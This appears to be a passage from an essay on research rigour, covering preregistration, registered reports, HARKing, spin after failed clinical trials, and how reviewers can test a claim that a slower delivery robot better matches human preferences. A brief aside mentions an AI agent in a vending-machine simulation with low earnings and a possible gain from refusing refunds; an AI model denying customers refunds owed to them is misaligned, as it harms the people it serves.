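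The first form matters because the choice of measure can decide whether a model looks successful. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model that predicts whether a post will receive at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts receive that many. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both could publish only the first result.

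The researchers tried the forms on six PhD students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The survey offered 12 possible outcomes, and the researchers had to remind several students to commit to their choices before training their models. One student later preferred a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the plan. Five of the six saw benefits in the procedure.

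The researchers asked the students what they would do if the model did worse than expected on the test data. Three said they would change the model and test it on the same data again. The new score would no longer be an independent check, so filling in the forms had not taught these students why the forms exist. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the forms made students' estimates more accurate.

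Machine-learning researchers have also tried a stricter arrangement, which psychologists call a registered report. At workshops on preregistration at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021, reviewers accepted papers before the researchers ran the experiments. If B's makers used this format, a journal would agree to publish their study whichever of the six sentences turned out to be true, so they would have less reason to hide a loss. Hofman and colleagues point out that registered reports are harder to organise, because somebody has to find qualified reviewers for each proposal. An ordinary preregistration needs only a third party to date the file.

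### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medicine has required advance registration for longer than most fields. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which were registered in advance, only 2 (8%) did.

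In 12 of the later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials, or 48% to 56%, which is close to the rate before 2000. B's makers changed their main outcome in this way when they moved from seconds to metres.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop, and their comparison can't separate its effect from that of other changes around 2000. They checked whether later trials had compared new drugs with stronger treatments, but about the same share used a placebo in both periods. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave a new treatment with less benefit to add.

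*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Few people would believe that psychologists are right 96% of the time, so the gap probably reflects selective publication or analysis in ordinary papers. Some of the gap may arise because researchers can choose the format and may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O’Mahony, 2023), a thesis comparing registered reports with matched papers, still described the evidence that the format works as intended as relatively thin.

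Preregistration without early review has a weaker record. A comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered found that the preregistered ones did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. They did typically have larger samples, and their researchers had more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed. Vaccaro mistakenly cites this comparison as evidence that preregistered studies report more null results.

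One possible reason is that researchers depart from their plans without telling anyone. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 early preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. Researchers had followed the plan exactly in only two, and in nine they disclosed none of the changes. A plan for B would do little good unless reviewers compared it with the finished paper. This comparison is easier when the plan lists eight short items and six possible conclusions than when it vaguely promises to "evaluate user preference".

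### Exploration, changed plans and pilots

Some researchers object that machine learning is exploratory and nobody can predict what a new method will do. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, accept much of this. They argue that most experiments in the field are exploratory but researchers present them as hypothesis tests, and that the field needs more exploratory experiments and more hypothesis tests. B's makers were exploring when they noticed that their slower robot gave people more room, which required no plan, but they do need a plan if they are going to announce that people prefer it.

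A related worry is that nobody knows the best training settings beforehand, so researchers have to search for them. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* suggests that researchers register the search method instead of its outcome. Even this is often unnecessary for a claim about preference, because B's makers can try a thousand settings without weakening the vote as evidence, provided they freeze B before voting starts and the raters played no part in the search.

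Plans also change for good reasons. Vaccaro allows researchers to write rules for foreseeable problems into the plan. B's makers might write that if the pilot shows a within-rater correlation of 0.2, they will recruit 55 raters instead of 37. If something unforeseen happens, such as a burst pipe closing the main corridor halfway through filming, they could record the change to the plan and its date before counting any votes, and report the result with and without the affected trips.

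Pilots are harder to deal with, because the makers can learn the answer from them before registering their prediction. Discarding the pilot votes solves part of the problem. If B had won a pilot by 15 votes to 5 through luck alone, counting those votes towards the 370 would give B about five more votes than expected from an evenly split population. Using fresh raters for all 370 votes removes that advantage.

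Fresh raters don't help if the makers used the pilot to find a leading question. B might get many more votes when raters are asked "Which robot is more considerate?" than when they are asked "Which robot would you rather have in this corridor?", and the same would happen in the main vote. The makers could register the first question and follow their plan, yet still not measure which robot people would rather have. They should publish every wording they tried. If two wordings seem equally fair, they could assign half the raters to each and report both results.

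### When a late hypothesis does little harm

The psychologist Mark Rubin thinks that critics exaggerate the harm of hypothesising after the results are known. In one example from *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022), a researcher finds that students who eat an apple every day report a better mood. The researcher then finds, in earlier work, a theory that vitamin C improves mood and evidence that apples contain plenty of it, and writes the paper as if this had been the hypothesis all along. Readers can still judge how plausible the theory was without the new result, then ask how much the result adds. Their judgment is sound even if the researcher has misled them about the timing.

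Rubin adds the condition that the case for the hypothesis must rest on earlier theory and evidence, not on the result the hypothesis is meant to explain. Otherwise the researcher counts the same result twice, first to make the hypothesis plausible and then to confirm it.

B's makers could meet this condition by finding earlier studies in which people disliked robots that passed too close, and reasoning that passers-by should prefer B. It would not matter that B's slowness prompted the search. But the apple researcher had measured mood, which was what the hypothesis was about. B's makers have measured only seconds and metres, so their claim would be only as plausible as the earlier studies make it.

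Critics of HARKing also worry that a determined researcher can find a theory to fit any result. Rubin answers that readers can recognise a poor theory and discount it. That works less well here, because people dislike both waiting and close passes. If B had been faster and passed closer, its makers could have given an equally good argument for speed. To judge either argument, readers would need to know how passers-by weigh waiting against close passes, which they can learn only from the passers-by.

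Once the makers have held a vote, Rubin's argument is stronger. If they report every vote they held, 214 out of 370 is the same evidence whether they predicted the preference in March or first thought of it in June. Rubin treats undisclosed repeated testing as a separate problem from late hypotheses, and expects reviewers and public data to expose much of what researchers leave out. But reviewers can't ask for the data from a vote in another building if they don't know it took place. If the makers have registered that vote, reviewers can find the record.

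## Judging a finished paper that measured no preference

Readers often meet this kind of claim in a finished paper, with no registered plan and no vote to check it against. Suppose B's makers never ran their vote and published this abstract instead:

> We present B, a robot that learns to deliver parcels in shared corridors. B averaged 48 seconds per trip over 50 trips, compared with 40 for the baseline, A. However, delivery time does not capture how people experience a robot. B passes pedestrians at 0.5 metres instead of 0.3, which shows that it is better aligned with human preferences.

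A reviewer can ask five questions about it, in this order:

1. Was the metric the declared goal?
2. When did the preference explanation first appear?
3. Which grade of evidence supports it?
4. Which rival explanations did the authors test?
5. Would the authors have discounted the metric if they had won on it?

### Putting the questions to robot B

The makers don't state their original goal in the abstract, so the reviewer has to look elsewhere. They may have promised faster deliveries in the introduction. The code is often better evidence, because training produces many versions of a robot and the makers need a rule for choosing one. If they kept the version with the shortest delivery time, delivery time was their goal, however they describe the project now.

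Dates help with the second question. Preprint servers keep earlier drafts, and code repositories record the date of each change. If the makers first logged passing distance a week after the final timing runs, they probably thought of the explanation after seeing the times. If they penalised close passes from the first day of training, they cared about passing distance before they saw the 48 seconds, and the reviewer should give them credit. Many teams upload all their code on the day they publish, though, so their repositories don't show which came first.

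The evidence in the abstract is passing distance, which is grade 3 because it is a proxy feature. This answer matters more than the first two because a good blinded vote would support the claim no matter how late the researchers thought of it.

The makers tested no rival explanations. The reviewer can ask for B's distance from furniture, and for all 50 delivery times to judge whether chance could explain the gap. The reviewer can also ask how B does at tasks that don't affect anyone's comfort, such as docking at its charger at night. Opus 4.8 had low earnings in the vending-machine simulation, and Andon Labs reported that it also underperformed on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate test. If good conduct doesn't lower scores on that test, the second low score suggests a weaker model.

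The rest of the paper may suggest what the makers would have written if B had been faster. For example, they may report that B takes 53 seconds without its memory module and 48 with it, and present this as proof that the module works. They would then be accepting delivery time as evidence only when it favours them. To defend this, they would need a reason that doesn't depend on which system won, like the one SDXL's developers gave for FID.

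B's makers are right that delivery time misses something, and a flawed metric is a good reason to doubt any score, high or low. If delivery time doesn't measure what people want, then A's 40 seconds and B's 48 seconds aren't evidence that people prefer either one. The makers were fair to dismiss A's win because of this flaw, but they then declared B the winner without the separate evidence that claim needed.

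### The claim at three strengths

The makers could rewrite their last sentence in three ways, depending on how much they want to claim:

| Strength | Wording |
|---|---|
| What the data show | "B took 8 seconds longer than A on average and passed pedestrians 0.2 metres farther away. We did not measure preferences." |
| What the data suggest | "Some pedestrians may prefer the wider berth, an explanation we thought of after seeing the delivery times." |
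| What would need a new study | "Most people who use this corridor would choose B over A." |

The first version of the claim belongs in the abstract. The second belongs in the discussion because it is a reason to run a study, not a finding. The third requires a vote that measures people's preferences.

### Favourable wording after failed clinical trials

Medical researchers have counted how often authors describe a disappointing result favourably. A clinical trial normally has a primary outcome, the measure its authors chose beforehand to decide whether the treatment works. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron and colleagues (2010) assessed the 72 of 616 trial reports from December 2006 that had a clear primary outcome with no statistically significant difference. They defined "spin" as reporting that, whatever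 the authors' motive, highlights a treatment's benefit despite such a result or distracts readers from it.

Muller, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Do infographics ‘spin’ the findings of health and medical research?*, applied much the same definition to 119 trials in leading journals. Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, studied 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and counted as spin any reporting practice that could mislead readers by emphasising benefit or playing down bad news. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* also counted an abstract as spin if it left out the treatment's adverse events.

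| Study | Trials | Where the spin was | Share with spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boutron and colleagues | 72 without a significant primary result | Conclusions of the abstract | 58% |
| Boutron and colleagues | The same 72 | Conclusions of the main text | 50% |
| Muller and colleagues | 119 without a significant result on at least one primary outcome | Abstract | 26% |
| Singstock and colleagues | 22 without a significant primary result | Anywhere in the report | 64% |
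| Singstock and colleagues | 46 with a significant primary result | Anywhere in the report | 20% |
| *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* | 160, whatever the result | Abstract | 97% |

The definition clearly affects the rate. Of the 160 physiotherapy abstracts, 90% did not mention adverse events, an omission that Boutron and colleagues' definition doesn't cover. The choice of trials matters too. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) gives rates of 47% to 71%, depending on the medical field, for abstracts of trials that did not confirm their hypothesis. Muller's 26% is well below that range. Muller's trials came from top journals, and 91% had been registered in advance. Either fact might explain the lower rate, but with only 11 unregistered trials, the study could hardly measure the effect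 of registration.

The myeloma figures suggest that authors use spin mainly when a trial fails, but part of the gap between 64% and 20% comes from how spin was defined. The reviewers counted optimistic language as spin only if it didn't fit the primary result, so a hopeful phrase that counted as spin after a failed trial could be a fair description of a successful one.

One of the myeloma study's categories of spin was blaming the trial's design for a failed result, which happened in 5 of the 71 trials. In one of them, the treatment had no significant effect on how long patients lived without their disease getting worse. Its paper cited "baseline imbalances" between the groups and still described the treatment as an important option. Such an imbalance may be a good reason to doubt the failed result, but it doesn't show that the treatment works. B's makers made the same mistake when they treated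 a flawed measure as support for a favourable verdict.

Favourable wording can change how readers judge a result. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment in which 300 clinicians read abstracts of cancer trials without a significant primary result. Half of them read versions that the researchers had rewritten to contain spin, and this group rated the treatments as more beneficial than the other half did. Asking a language model for a second opinion may not help, since *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) found that 22 models were more susceptible to spin than people were.

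For 250 cancer trials, Windisch (2026) compared the verdict that the conclusion suggested with whether the trial met its primary endpoint. Readers can protect themselves with the same check. Someone who read only the last sentence of B's abstract would probably guess that B had beaten A.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A medical reviewer can usually look up a study's primary outcome, but a robotics paper may report six metrics without identifying a main one. In that case, nobody can be certain that the robot failed.

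The results also differ, because a nonsignificant trial has failed to show a difference, while B took longer than A. Researchers who stress a secondary outcome, such as a drug's effect on tumour size, have at least measured it, but B's makers did not measure preference.

A robot's makers may have a better excuse for changing the measure than doctors do. Doctors have argued for decades about which outcomes matter, though even they often use substitutes for them. Only one of the 71 myeloma trials had overall survival as its primary outcome. Delivery time may have been the easiest thing to record, so a switch to passing distance could be an improvement.

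For these reasons, the medical rates can't be used to estimate how often machine-learning researchers excuse a low score by appealing to preference. Nobody seems to have counted that. The closest work is *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which collected 10,641 claims from 872 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. Eight language models scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how far its wording went beyond the evidence in the same paper. Two human experts each rated 30 claims, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the automated scores (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The scores measure exaggeration of every kind, so a false excuse in modest language could go unnoticed.

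### What outsiders can still do

If B's makers released videos or the trained software, other researchers can run the missing preference vote. Videos are easier to use, but the makers probably hand-picked them. With the software and a suitable robot, researchers can film new trips, and a vote on those could fully support the claim for the people and corridors in the study.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, show how to blind a study of saved material. They generated 180 conversations with three language models under four different system prompts. They then removed the prompts, gave each conversation a random number, and withheld the key until two outside coders had finished scoring. The coders judged features of the answers, such as whether they helped the user check the facts, but the procedure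 would also work for a preference vote.

Removing labels doesn't always hide the source. One prompt told the models to state their assumptions and uncertainty, and a coder might have recognised its effects. Anyone who has read B's abstract could recognise B by its wide berth, so the raters should not have read it. The coders also met after a first round, tightened their definitions, and rescored the same 180 conversations. The published agreement figures come from that second round and may be too high. A vote on B should use new clips after any practice round.

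Without any raters, outsiders can estimate how much time the wider berth could have cost. Assume that both robots travel at one metre per second and take two metres to move aside and two to move back. If A moves 0.5 metres sideways and B moves 0.7, B's extra distance for each person it passes is

2 × (√(2² + 0.7²) − √(2² + 0.5²)) ≈ 0.11 metres

That adds about a tenth of a second per person, so even ten people would account for about one of the eight seconds. B might also slow down near people, which you could check in the trip logs. Suppose B falls three seconds behind A while somebody is within three metres, and another five while nobody is. Unless B starts slowing down from farther away, its behaviour around people explains at most three of the eight seconds. The estimate that a vending agent gains at most $424 by refusing refunds is a similar upper limit.

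This calculation can show that the makers' explanation is too small for the gap, but not that anyone likes the wider berth.

Outsiders with the software can also check whether preference increases with the amount of the behaviour. They could set B's clearance to 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 metres, keep everything else the same, and have blinded raters compare each version with A. If B wins more votes as the distance grows, people probably like the extra room. If its share of the votes doesn't change, they may like something else about B, such as a quieter motor.

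Changing the distance deliberately matters because in ordinary recordings, B's widest passes would mostly take place in the widest corridors, and raters might be responding to the corridor. The relation may also reverse at some point, since a robot that always keeps a metre of clearance could block a narrow passage. This study takes the most work, but it could show both that people prefer B and whether clearance is the reason.

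### Matching the claim to the evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose that researchers state the level at which they gathered their evidence for an alignment claim. They distinguish four levels:

- model: what training did to the model
- response: the quality of its answers to fixed inputs
- interaction: how it behaves over a longer exchange with a user
- deployment: how the whole system works in its real setting, with its users, rules and oversight

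They imagine two medical tools built on the same model. One answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medications and allergies. Tests of the model alone can't distinguish the tools, although one may be much safer.

The experiment supports this point. A system prompt that asked for help with checking answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for such help from 0.42 to 2.00, the top of the scale. The same prompt left GPT-4o at 0.33. Each average covers only 12 conversations, but Claude's rise is too large for the small sample to explain.

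Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that evidence at one level is enough for a claim at that level but gives "only an upper bound" for claims at higher levels. If they mean that a complete system can't do better than its model does alone, their own result for Claude contradicts them. A safer conclusion is that lower-level evidence doesn't settle a higher-level claim.

They offer a reporting template with six rows, in which "not measured" is an acceptable answer. It is designed for language models, but B's makers could adapt it:

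| Row | Entry for robot B |
|---|---|
| Level of the claim | Deployment: people prefer B in shared corridors |
| Evidence about the model | Training method; 48 seconds against A's 40 |
| Evidence about interaction | Passing distance of 0.5 metres; preference not measured |
| Surrounding software | Same speed limit and route planner for both robots |
| Setting | One corridor, 50 trips, no record of who was there |
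| Scope of the claim | B is slower than A and passes wider in this corridor |

The first and last rows don't match, and a reviewer would see that in seconds. The template doesn't require B's makers to correct the abstract, and Vishwarupe and colleagues present it as an aid to honesty, not a certificate. The template also has no row for when the explanation first appeared or for whose preference the authors mean by "people", so B's makers would need to add both.

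### Recording a metric's flaws in advance

Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, propose a standard way to describe a test. Their questionnaire has 27 questions in five groups: who made the evaluation and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable and valid it is. They call the last group "alignment", meaning the fit between a test and what it is supposed to measure, not between a machine and people's wishes.

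They filled in example cards for three well-known tests. The card for ImageNet, a picture-recognition test, lists two flaws: an estimated 5% of its labels are wrong, which can lower an accurate model's score, and models may have seen the test pictures in training, which can inflate their scores. On the card for HumanEval, a programming test, they note that the prompt's format can change results by 10%. Researchers could cite some of these flaws to explain their own model's low score and others to question a rival's high score.

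A completed card can still be wrong. The card for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots, also describes the test as a continuous arena with periodic updates, which sounds like a different evaluation, Chatbot Arena. Bordes and colleagues don't test whether such cards change what researchers claim. Their three examples show only that the form can describe different kinds of test.

A card is most useful when written before the results are in. The card for delivery time might include a warning that the clock runs until somebody opens the door, that the measure ignores passing distance, and that nobody should use it to judge comfort. B's makers could then cite a known flaw instead of one they noticed after B scored worse. The same warning would apply to A's 40 seconds, and to the next robot from B's makers if it finishes in 38.
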